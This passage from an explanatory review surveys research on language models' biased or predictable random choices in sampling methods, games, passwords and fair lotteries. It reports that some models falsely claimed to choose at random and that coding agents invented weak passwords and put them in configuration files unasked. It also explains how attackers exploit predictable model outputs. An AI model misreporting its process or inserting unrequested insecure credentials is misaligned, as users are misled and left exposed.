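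In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) aimed for a more general skill. They combined more than 40 data sources into over 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as individual people's opinions, poems in a given form, and numbers drawn from known distributions. Each training text describes a task and then lists example outputs in random order. The training penalizes errors only on the outputs. Before the first output, the model has seen only the description, so it does best by giving each valid answer the right probability. For later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier ones.

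The researchers then tested the models on data sources left out of training, including random draws from an urn. For the urn, the table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's probabilities and the correct ones.

| Model | Base | Chat version | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.032 |

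Across all seven tests of this kind and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in ten of 21 comparisons, matched it in ten and did worse in one. On 22 tasks where software could check validity, the tuned Gemma model gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 requests, compared with 6.2 for the better of the base and chat versions.

The choice of data explains part of the improvement. The same kind of training on an equally large set of tasks with single correct answers gave less accurate probabilities and fewer different valid answers. Starting from the chat model instead of the base model worked almost as well, which suggests that the narrowing from ordinary post-training is largely reversible. But the tuned models generally do worse than chat models and about as well as base models at standard tasks, and they often ignore instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen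 and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for the two purposes. *PRISM* (2026) describes a training method that lets users control how varied a model's answers are, and reports that it keeps attempts at maths and coding problems varied during reinforcement learning.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access | Where the randomness comes from | Extra work for each answer |
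|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature or a different cutoff | Decoding settings, or the logits for a custom cutoff | Sampling software | None |
| String Seed of Thought | Prompt only | Token draws in one string | A string and a calculation |
| Dual-seed comparison | Prompt only | Token draws in two strings | Two strings and a longer calculation |
| Verbalized rejection sampling | Prompt and a program that flips coins | The program and the model | One to two requests on average, with reasoning |
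| Verbalized sampling | Prompt and a program that draws from the list | The program | A list, which the program can reuse |
| External randomizer | A tool, or a number in the prompt | The tool or program | One random number |
| Fine-tuning | Model weights and suitable examples | Sampling software | None after training |

When the options and their odds are known, an external randomizer is the most accurate of these methods and needs little extra text. It is also the safest when someone might try to predict the answer. Guo and colleagues warn against using strings written by a model for security or for decisions with money at stake.

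The methods that need only a prompt are useful in an ordinary chat window, where the user may have no tool to give the model. They need a fairly capable model, since Misaki and Akiba found that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often got the calculation wrong. They also produce more text over many answers, because the model has to write new strings for each one, while a program can draw from one verbalized list thousands of times.

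Open-ended requests are harder because there is no list of options for a random number to pick from. For these, Misaki and Akiba let DeepSeek-R1 use its string in any way. On creative tasks, it often wrote a template and used different parts of the string to fill in the details. Across 100 open-ended prompts, it gave an average of 6.2 clearly different answers in eight attempts at each prompt. When the prompt only asked for a diverse answer, the average was 4.7, and raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 increased that to 5.6.

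## Games and passwords: when predictable choices are exploited

A biased pick does little harm unless someone is trying to guess it. In games, and in anything that depends on a secret, an opponent who knows which choice is likely can exploit it.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the rounds and loses 20%. If each round is worth one point, the player loses an average of 0.3 points a round. A player who chooses each move a third of the time has no such weakness, because every reply wins, ties and loses equally often.

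A mixed strategy is a plan that picks among actions with set probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. When the same players meet repeatedly, each choice must also be independent of earlier ones, because an opponent can exploit any pattern.

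### A prize that should not matter

In rock-paper-scissors, a model could reach the right odds just by treating all three moves alike. Foster used a harder game, asymmetric matching pennies, from a 2001 paper by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. These are their earnings in dollars in the version with a base prize of 10:

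| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row 10k, Column 10 | Row 10, Column 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 10, Column 20 | Row 20, Column 10 |

The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8, so Row's largest prize is 20, 40 or 80 dollars. Row earns most when the players choose Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and Column earns most from the other two combinations.

If either player always made the same choice, the other could exploit it, so both must mix. A player will only mix between two actions that earn the same on average, because otherwise the better one would be worth choosing every time. Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column's two actions earn the same when

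10p + 20(1 − p) = 20p + 10(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/2. Now let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's two actions earn the same when

10kq + 10(1 − q) = 10q + 20(1 − q)

which gives q = 1/k.

Row's prize appears only in the second equation, which determines how Column should play. Raising it from 20 to 80 dollars should cut Column's share of Left from 50% to 12.5%, but Row should still play Top 50% of the time, even though the bigger prize seems to make Top more attractive. If Row played Top more than half the time, Column would earn more from Right than from Left and would always play Right. Row could then no longer win the 80 dollars and would do better with Bottom.

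### What the models played

Foster tested the same six models as in the task with stated probabilities. Each decision came from a separate conversation about a one-off game with "another participant", and no money changed hands. The prompt did not give the equilibrium or suggest randomizing.

With reasoning on, all six models responded to their own prize. As Row with k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% of Goeree and Holt's human subjects. With k = 4, five models chose Top at least 97% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it 64% of the time.

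Choosing Top can be reasonable. With k = 8, it earns more on average than Bottom whenever Column plays Left more than one time in eight. Against a Column player who ignored the prize and played Left and Right equally often, Top would average 45 dollars and Bottom 15. But a Column player who predicted Top would always choose Right and earn 20 dollars, a third more than the equilibrium average of 15, while Row would get only 10.

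The models differed more when playing as Column. With k = 8, Gemini never chose Left, while Qwen3.8 chose it in 2% of replies and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 47%. Gemma 4 (15%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (17%) were closest to the equilibrium of 12.5%.

But a model's overall share can be near the equilibrium even when its choices are very predictable. Nemotron's share was 47% because it picked whichever action the prompt listed first in about 95% of its Column replies, and Foster listed each action first half the time. When k = 2, the game is symmetric and gives Row no reason to prefer either action. In that case, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its Row replies, and the other models did so at least 96% of the time.

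The resemblance to people also depends on the setup. When answering without reasoning, Qwen3.8 chose Top only 65% of the time and Nemotron 55%, while Gemma 4 still chose it 97% of the time. Gemini may have recognized the experiment. Goeree's or Holt's name appeared in its reasoning in 42% of the Row replies that Foster searched for k = 4, and in 27% for k = 8.

### Working out the mix, then picking one action

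Foster read 68 of the replies in full to see how the models decided. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly, then argued for a single action. Haiku did the same in its Column replies, except that in three of the 20 it got its own probability wrong or didn't finish calculating it. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

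When the reply for Column was Right, the stated reason was often that Right has the larger equilibrium probability. This is the same mistake as answering A every time when told to choose A with a probability of 70%. When Gemma 4 or Haiku chose Left, the stated reason was that both actions would earn Column the same, with the two players' combined earnings as the tiebreaker.

This is partly logical, because Top and Bottom earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. A player who meets that opponent once therefore loses nothing by picking Top. Randomizing protects only against an opponent who can predict the choice.

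A language model's choices are easy to predict because anyone can question another copy of it. With k = 8, two Row replies from the same model to the same prompt agreed at least 90% of the time, compared with 50% in equilibrium. Foster points out that an opponent could play against one company's agent and use what it learned against every other agent that runs on the same model.

Higher temperatures do not solve the problem, because they move choices towards an even split whether or not the equilibrium is even. When Gemma 4 played Column with k = 8, the correct rate of choosing Left was 12.5%, but it chose Left in 28% of its immediate answers at a temperature of 0.25 and in 32% at 1.5.

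### Offering a random number

Foster then offered the models the same random number tool that had let them follow stated probabilities accurately, but in the game they had to decide whether to use it and with what odds. To measure how exploitable the models were, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, using one half to choose the opponent's best action and the other to calculate what that action would earn. The gains in the table are relative to the opponent's equilibrium earnings and are averaged over both roles and all three values of k. The figures for tool use cover both roles with k = 8.

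| Model | Top at k = 8, no tool | Top at k = 8, with tool | Used the tool at k = 8 | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 55% | 99% | 26% | −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 58% | 85% | 24% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 78% | 38% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 99% | 2% | 24% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99% | 74% | 56% | 22% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 53% | 93% | 56% | 14% |

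The tool made every model harder to exploit, but an opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% against four of the six. The gains against Haiku and GPT-6 Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated gain against Luna was almost the same as against Qwen3.8, which gave four times as many replies, so Luna's result may only reflect its smaller sample.

Several models used the tool least often when the temptation was greatest. Gemma 4 requested a number in 98% of decisions with k = 2, where it had no reason to prefer either action, but in only 2% with k = 8. Its drop from 24% to 11% therefore came mostly from the symmetric games, where it stopped always picking the first-listed action. Gemini used the tool in every decision with k = 2 and in 38% with k = 8.

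Nemotron's weakness was its choice of odds. It nearly always requested a number, but as Column with k = 8 it played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. A Row player who always chose Top would then earn about 31 dollars a game, compared with 18.75 in equilibrium.

Foster concludes that users should test separately whether a model can choose the right odds and whether it can follow them. If the user already knows the right odds, stating them and providing the tool is safer than providing the tool alone.

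### Recognizing when to randomize

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, made randomizing even easier by supplying a random choice that had already been made. The game is based on an old Chinese story about General Tian Ji's horse races. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and runs each horse once. In every round, both players secretly pick a horse. The player with the faster horse earns a point, and if the horses tie, each player earns half a point. The player with more points after seven rounds wins.

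If the opponent picks at random from the remaining horses, a player scores the same number of points on average whatever order they race their own horses in, so they gain nothing by trying to match their slowest horse against the opponent's fastest. Yang checked numerically that no counter-strategy does better, so both players picking at random is an equilibrium.

Before each choice, the software privately showed each of the five models a randomly selected horse as an optional suggestion. Yang measured how closely the models' choices matched these suggestions. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored them under every prompt. Doubao kept running its fastest horse early, even after losing.

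GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash often followed the suggestions when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium and they faced another strong model. When the prompt instead included the story and encouraged clever strategies, even these models sometimes used fixed plans. In one game, o4-mini correctly guessed that random play was the equilibrium, then concluded that the best strategy was probably more complicated.

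The clearest success came with a prompt that gave away the answer, so it is better evidence that models can follow advice than that they recognize when to randomize. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments under each prompt, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier. The strong models had good reason to stop randomizing against weak ones. Equilibrium play guarantees that a player cannot be exploited, but a player who can predict an opponent's moves should take advantage of them.

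### An opponent that can see the probabilities

West and Potts measured how much a model would lose to an opponent that could see the probabilities of its next move. Their versions of Llama 3.1 played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read these probabilities and played whatever beats the most likely move. In a second game, hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one.

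The program's success rate is easy to interpret. In either game, it beats the model whenever the model makes its most likely choice, so the model's losses show how much probability it puts on that choice. These are the results for the versions with 70 billion parameters:

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, wins | Rock-paper-scissors, losses | Hide-and-seek, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 33% | 33% | 14% |
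| Base model | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| Tulu 3, SFT only | 26% | 48% | 47% |
| Tulu 3, SFT and DPO | 21% | 55% | 65% |
| Tulu 3, full recipe | 22% | 56% | 67% |
| Meta's chat model | 17% | 67% | 69% |

The base model did best overall. In rock-paper-scissors, it and the SFT version lost about equally often, so they were about equally predictable. The base model did better because it won more of the remaining rounds, while the SFT version tied more of them. In hide-and-seek, the SFT version was much more predictable than the base model, and further training made it even more predictable.

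All the post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern. At times, Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model was almost certain to make one particular move.

These results are close to a worst case because an ordinary opponent can't read a model's probabilities. But an opponent with access to the same model could estimate those probabilities by repeating the prompt, much as Foster did.

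### Inside the models

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (April 2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, searched language models' internal calculations for the cause of non-equilibrium play. They tested four open models on several games, but their main finding concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player in that game earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to defect, though both would earn more by cooperating.

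When asked for an immediate answer, three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated what each model would have answered after each layer. In Llama-3-8B, defection was the more likely answer through the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end, before the last layer reduced it to 39%. Llama-3-70B showed a similar late rise, but its last layer reduced the probability only to 82%.

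Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could also control the effect by varying the strength of one pattern of activity they had isolated in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B. This moved the probability of cooperation smoothly between 0 and 92.5%. The effect depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the larger models cooperated only about 36% to 52% of the time, and the late rise disappeared in Llama-3-8B. The rise also occurs in a base model, so instruction tuning did not create it.

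This is good evidence about why some models cooperate, but it does not explain why models fail to randomize. The equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma requires no randomness, since both players always defect. Adjusting the same pattern had no reliable effect on choices in matching pennies, where the equilibrium does require randomness.

In their behavioral tests, the three larger models played 50 rounds of matching pennies and came very close to the equilibrium frequencies of 50% each, which the prompt had stated. But they did this by switching back and forth in a regular pattern, as models in Foster's other task did when they could see their past choices. In some pairings of two different models, one player finished as many as 64 points ahead, although both chose each side almost exactly half the time.

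The researchers also generated 12 neutrally labeled games whose only equilibrium was mixed. None of the four models came near that equilibrium in any of the games. In five of them, Llama-3-8B, playing against itself at temperature zero, repeated a single pair of moves from the second round on. One side then lost every remaining round, although its prompt included the payoffs and its opponent never changed its move.

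### How well people do

In the 1950s, engineers built machines that exploited people's habits in this kind of game. David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a penny-matching machine out of relays, and the abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (posted online by Bell Labs in 2009) presents it as a step towards computers that adapt to their surroundings. His colleague Claude Shannon described a "Mind-Reading (?) Machine" in a 1953 memo. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains that a person moves a lever left or right while the machine secretly predicts the direction. The machine scores a point if its prediction is right, and the person scores if it is wrong. The machine predicts that patterns in the person's past moves will continue. It could not beat someone who moved the lever at random, but Boing Boing found a modern version very hard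 to beat.

Volunteers in laboratories also fall short of equilibrium. In a well-known 1987 experiment, Barry O'Neill had pairs of people play a card game 105 times for small sums. The equilibrium was to play a joker 40% of the time and each of three other cards 20% of the time. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) reanalysed the 5,250 decisions and firmly rejected the hypothesis that the players' actions won equally often, as they would in equilibrium. Students' choices in such experiments also generally depend on their earlier ones.

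Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared six models with people by giving the models the instructions from a human rock-paper-scissors experiment. A win with rock paid more than other wins, so the equilibrium was 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. The study found a detectable pattern, in which a player's next move depended significantly on the last result, for 36 of 90 people (40%) and in 63 of 126 model runs (50%).

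The models did worse against one predictable opponent, a program that repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. On average, people won about six more rounds than they lost against it, while the models lost about six more than they won. DeepSeek-R1 lost by 20 rounds. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models adapt less well than people.

People may have had an accidental advantage, however, because they tend to repeat a winning move and this program repeats a losing one. A person who beat it once and followed that habit would beat it again without noticing the rule. Against a program with a different rule, the models won by a larger margin than people did.

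Professional athletes have much more practice and more at stake. A tennis serve resembles matching pennies because the server chooses a direction and the receiver tries to anticipate it. In equilibrium, serves to the left and right must win equally often, because otherwise the server would use the better side more.

Gauriot and colleagues tested this on nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. The win rates of male professionals fit the equilibrium very well. The fit was somewhat looser for women, though it was good when the receiver was higher-ranked. The receiver's rank matters because the receiver's anticipation makes the two directions equally good. But servers of both sexes chose directions that depended on their previous serves, which an attentive receiver could exploit. This dependence was weaker among higher-ranked men than among lower-ranked men.

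Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reached the less flattering conclusion that some serve directions won significantly more often than others for most of the elite men they studied. Their analysis included serves aimed at the receiver's body and allowed for the possibility that repeating a serve makes it easier to hit or to return. They estimated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by always choosing the best direction.

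That estimate assumes Djokovic would not adjust, and Anderson and colleagues warn that receivers would eventually learn such a fixed plan. Small advantages also add up over a service game, so a player who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games. The two studies may be compatible, because serve directions could be equally good on average but unequal in particular situations.

Penalty kicks in soccer also support equilibrium play, though from much smaller samples. Gauriot and colleagues describe a study of 1,417 kicks in which only two of 22 regular kickers had significantly different success rates on the two sides. With so few kicks per player, the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

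### Passwords written by models

Choosing a password is a game against an unknown opponent who may get millions of guesses. *Vibe Password Generation*, a report by the security company Irregular, describes sending Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" in 50 new conversations. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. The security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to the test in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (February 2026).

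That password has 16 characters and mixes capital letters, lower-case letters, digits and symbols. Popular strength checkers rated one of the model's similar-looking passwords at about 100 bits, and one predicted that it would take centuries to crack. If someone picks each character at random from a set of 70, a 16-character password does have about 98 bits of entropy:

16 × log₂ 70 ≈ 98

But a checker examines only the finished password, not the method that produced it. Its rating is right only if that method was equally likely to produce any of a huge number of other passwords. An attacker who knows that Claude wrote the password would try Claude's most common passwords first, and in Irregular's sample the first guess would have been right 36% of the time.

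The list shows other signs of the bias. More than half of the passwords began with a capital G, six characters appeared in all 50, and most letters of the alphabet never appeared. No password used the same character twice. Only about 16% of random 16-character passwords from the same character set would have no repeats, so the model was avoiding them, as post-trained models do when they write lists of numbers.

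Irregular estimated that Claude's passwords had about 27 bits of entropy, based on how often each character appeared at each position. This estimate is probably too high, because it adds up the uncertainty at each position as if the characters were independent, but the first few characters make the rest much easier to predict.

Entropy can also overstate how safe a password is. Suppose a model gives one favourite password 36% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 2⁹⁰ others. The entropy would be almost 59 bits, but an attacker would succeed on the first guess more than a third of the time. Limits on login attempts, which normally stop an attacker from trying millions of passwords, would offer little protection against that guess.

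GPT-5.2 had a different weakness. Its first suggestions in 50 conversations were nearly all different, but almost all began with "v". For one 20-character password, Irregular used the model's token probabilities to estimate the uncertainty at each character. The total was about 20 bits, equivalent to a random choice among a million passwords, while a randomly generated password of that length would have more than 120 bits. Most characters were easier to predict than a coin flip, and one was a "2" with a probability of 99.7%. The estimate is rough because it covers only one answer and the interface showed only the five most likely tokens at each step.

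Raising Claude's temperature from 0.7 to its maximum of 1 barely helped, and the most common password still came up twice in ten attempts. An attacker's real chance of success would depend on how the user worded the request, which model answered, and what other instructions it had.

A simple remedy is to use ordinary software that generates secure random passwords. Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, can call such a program with a single command. But Irregular found that, as in Foster's game, the models did not always use the source of randomness available to them. When asked to "generate" a password, the coding tool Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a secure generator, but when asked to "suggest" one, it made up its own. Google's Gemini-CLI behaved the same way.

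Agents can also create passwords that nobody asked for. When a developer asks an agent to set up a database, the agent might put a password it made up in the configuration file, where the developer may never look. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for fragments typical of Claude and Gemini passwords and found dozens of matches, including some in test code and setup instructions. It recommends that companies replace any password a model may have written, and that developers make their agents use a secure generator.

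## Fair allocation by lot

A biased pick can also harm people when nobody is trying to predict it. Suppose ten patients need the last free bed in a clinic, and the staff ask a chat model to choose one at random. The patient who matches the model's most frequent answer will probably get the bed, and the other nine have little chance. Whether that wrongs them depends on why people draw lots.

### Why draw lots

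In *Fairness*, the philosopher John Broome (1991) gives an influential account of fairness based on claims. A person has a claim to something if others owe it to them, as a doctor owes treatment to a patient. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should be satisfied equally.

If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but would waste the kidney. A lottery is less fair because one patient still goes without, but both have the same chance, and Broome counts that chance as a partial substitute for the kidney. Piller argues in *Treating Broome Fairly* that this view has an odd consequence, which is that children who would rather cancel a family outing than let a sibling win the draw for it have a valid complaint about fairness. Their parents may still hold the draw, because fairness is only one of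 the things that matter.

The political scientist Peter Stone (2009) argues in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* that a lottery's fairness depends partly on the intentions of whoever hands out the good. Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* describes a lottery as "sanitizing" a decision, because no bribe, friendship or prejudice can influence which name is drawn. The book also rejects Broome's idea that a chance of getting the good can be a substitute for it. If a chance made up for losing, the losers ought to get a bigger chance than the winner, which no lottery can arrange. This is a good objection to treating the chance as compensation, but it has less force against Piller's reading, which requires only that the patients be treated equally in one respect, as they are before the draw.

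One worry is that a lottery ignores differences that matter, such as how ill each patient is. Stone accepts that a draw excludes good reasons along with bad ones, and recommends it only when the bad ones would do more damage. Broome would instead weight the draw, so that someone with a slightly weaker claim gets a slightly smaller chance rather than none.

Weighted lotteries can also produce strange results. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, adapt an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving and another has 1%, a lottery with those weights would pick the second patient one time in a hundred, which seems very unfair to the first. They propose giving the good directly to people with clearly stronger claims and drawing lots only among those near the cut-off.

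### The 1969 draft lottery

People usually want a draw to give everyone an equal chance, to be unpredictable, and to be open to checking. Anyone who can foresee the result could arrange the list to favor a friend. A clerk who rolls a die in a locked office gives everyone an equal and unpredictable chance, but the losers can't check the roll. People can check a draw held in public, but it may still be predictable or give unequal chances.

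On 1 December 1969, US officials drew 366 capsules from a glass bowl on live television to decide the order in which young men would be called up during the Vietnam War. Each capsule held a date. Men born on the first date drawn got number 1 and would go first. Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2020), in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?*, give the average number for each month:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
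|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 203 | 226 | 204 | 208 | 196 | 182 | 174 | 157 | 183 | 149 | 122 |

In a fair draw, the expected average draft number for each month is 183.5, give or take about 18 by chance. December's average was 62 below that. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) reports a correlation of −0.226 between a date's place in the year and its draft number. Random orderings of 366 dates give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.052, so this one is more than four standard deviations from zero. Of the first 183 dates drawn, 109 fell in the second half of the year and 74 in the first. Fewer than one in 2,000 fair draws would be that lopsided.

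The preparations offer a likely explanation. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) reprints an account of how two officials mixed the capsules. They put the January capsules in a box, pushed the February capsules into them with a cardboard divider, and did the same with each later month, so January's capsules were mixed 11 times and December's only once. One of the officials shook the box, carried it up three flights of stairs and later brought it back down. Nobody stirred the capsules once they were in the bowl, and people mostly drew from the top.

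The selection service had made a similar mistake in 1940, when workers poured numbered capsules into the bowl in batches of about a hundred. None of the numbers from 300 to 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which would happen by chance less than once in 10^41 attempts.

Broome and Stone would probably judge the 1969 draw differently. The official in charge didn't know which end of the box the capsules had come out of, so nobody could have said beforehand whether early or late birthdays were at greater risk. The draw therefore prevented favouritism, which is what Stone requires of a lottery. But men born in December did not get the equal chance that Broome thinks they were owed.

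The statistician John Tukey helped to repair the procedure. In draft testimony for a Senate hearing, Tukey wrote that "randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result" and that people have to judge the process. Tukey also recommended combining independent draws. If two people each toss a coin and the result depends on whether the coins match, one fair coin is enough to make the result fair. With heads probabilities of ½ + a and ½ + b, the coins match with probability

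(½ + a)(½ + b) + (½ − a)(½ − b) = ½ + 2ab

Two coins that each land heads 60% of the time match 52% of the time. If one coin is fair, they match 50% of the time, even if the other coin has two heads.

For the next lottery, in July 1970, officials put dates in one rotating cylinder and draft numbers in another. They used tables of random numbers to set the loading order of the capsules, then turned the cylinders for an hour before the draw. This time, 94 of the 182 lowest numbers went to birthdays in the first half of the year and 88 to birthdays in the second half, which is as even as one could expect.

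### Ten claimants and a model

The clinic's ten patients should each have a 10% chance. A model's preferences change that in a way that depends on how the staff present the list. If wᵢ measures how strongly the model is drawn to patient i, that patient's chance is

pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

| What the model prefers | Better-placed patients | Worse-placed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
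| The number 7, as strongly as GPT-4o does | 97% for patient 7 | 0.3% each, on average |
| Early positions in the list | 15.5% for the first | 6.4% for the eighth |
| Women's names, by 2.2 to 1 | 13.8% for each of five women | 6.3% for each of five men |

The second row assumes that the staff number the patients and ask the model only for a number from 1 to 10. The figures in the other two rows come from experiments that did not ask for random picks, so they illustrate the size of the problem but do not predict what a model would do in the clinic.

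The position figures come from *CCD-Bench* (2025), in which 17 models chose among ten options that represented different cultural regions. When models chose the option for Eastern Europe, it was listed first 15.5% of the time and eighth 6.4% of the time. Its position effect was one of the two strongest, but *CCD-Bench* classes it as negligible by its statistical measure. That may be reasonable for a benchmark, but in a lottery the same effect would make one patient's chance 2.4 times another's.

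Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing a choice between named people. They gave small open models a sentence with a blank, such as one about someone filling out taxes, and asked which of two first names fitted better. For otherwise evenly matched names, the odds of choosing the first-listed name ranged from 2.5 to 1 to 22 to 1, equivalent to probabilities of 71% to 96%. Putting a male-sounding name second raised the odds of the first name by a further factor of 1.3 to 2.2. Most models also favoured older and more popular names. Some sentences invited stereotypes, so the name effects might be weaker when a model is asked to pick a winner at random.

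Evidence on longer lists is mixed. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked early entries more often as the list grew, even when the researchers numbered the entries in reverse. The questions had correct answers, and the models increasingly missed correct answers that came late in the list. But in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models choosing from a randomly ordered list of songs picked almost evenly across positions, and people showed more position bias than the models did.

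Shuffling the list before each request removes the effect of position bias. If a proper random number generator set the order, even a model that always picks the first entry would give everyone a 10% chance, but the shuffle would be making the random selection and the model would add nothing. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for certain names, though replacing the names with neutral labels before the shuffle would.

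A model's bias is easier to exploit than the badly mixed capsules of 1969. The officials could not have known whom their mistake would favour, but a model's bias is stable, so anyone can find out which choices it favours by repeating the request. A member of staff could try several orderings of the list and submit one from which the model usually picks a friend. The lottery would then lose its sanitizing effect as well as its equal chances.

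### When a model says it chose at random

Models sometimes claim to have chosen at random, as in the reasoning about imaginary random number generators that Gu and colleagues collected. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such claims are true when the choice is between social groups. Ten open models had to choose between two options, such as a woman and a man, when nothing in the prompt settled the question. Some replies said the choice was random. For cases where a model said this in both orders of the same two options, the researchers measured how often it chose the same group both times. Random choices would match 50% of the time. A model that always chose the same group would score 100%, and one that always chose the same letter, A or B, would score 0%.

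None of the 50 combinations of model and benchmark scored between 45% and 55%. Forty-five scored higher, which means that the model tended to stick with a group, and five scored lower. The researchers found the claims of randomness by keyword search, which they call brittle, but errors from that method are unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

A model can score high without either group losing overall, if it reliably chooses the woman in half the scenarios and the man in the other half. Qwen3.6 may be an example. When choosing who should get a benefit, it stuck with the same group in 79% of the supposedly random pairs, but across all its replies on that benchmark it chose women only three percentage points more often than men.

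In a more controlled test, the models were told to answer randomly. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often four of them chose women to receive a benefit and men as the likely source of a toxic remark.

| Model | Benefit, usual prompt | Benefit, told to answer randomly | Toxic remark, usual prompt | Toxic remark, told to answer randomly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77 | 72 | 95 | 92 |
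| Qwen2.5 32B | 16 | 22 | 97 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 10 | 11 | 85 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 3 | −5 | 88 | 22 |

Llama hardly responded to the instruction. A gap of 72 points means it chose the woman 86% of the time. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that most models respond "anything but randomly". That description is fair for the older models, but gpt-oss-120B and the newest Qwen models came much closer to parity on most of the benchmarks. Even a gap of zero would not prove that a model chose at random, because a model that always answers A also has a gap of zero once the researchers swap the options. The study included no closed models, such as GPT or Claude.

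### One model, many institutions

If many institutions use the same model, the stakes are higher than in the clinic's single draw, because someone the model ranks low may lose at all of them. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor for automated hiring tools.

Suppose several employers each interview a quarter of the same pool of equally qualified applicants. If they all follow one fixed ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interview, however many employers there are. If each employer runs an independent lottery instead, the share rejected by all m employers is 0.75^m, which is 32% for four employers and 6% for ten. The total number of interviews is the same, but more people get at least one. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) use the term "systemic exclusion rate" for the share of people whom everyone rejects. Jain and colleagues also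 cite Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) for a disadvantage to the institutions, which cannot learn from candidates whom none of them ever selects.

A shared favourite answer would have the same effect as a shared ranking. Suppose ten charities have the same numbered list of ten people, and each chooses a winner by asking GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 10. Person number 7 would win nearly every time, whereas ten fair draws would give each person a 65% chance of winning at least once.

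Jain and colleagues argue that institutions that use machine learning to allocate scarce goods should often add randomness on purpose. They draw on Broome's argument that everyone with a claim should have a chance. They also argue that a model's estimates of the strength of people's claims are uncertain, and a strict cut-off treats tiny differences between these estimates as if they were real.

One study used Swiss data on unemployed people to measure how much a lottery would reduce the accuracy of selection for a hypothetical programme. The programme had places for a quarter of them and aimed to reach those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those selected were in fact unemployed for that long. Filling half of the places by a lottery among people near the cut-off reduced this figure by only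 0.8%.

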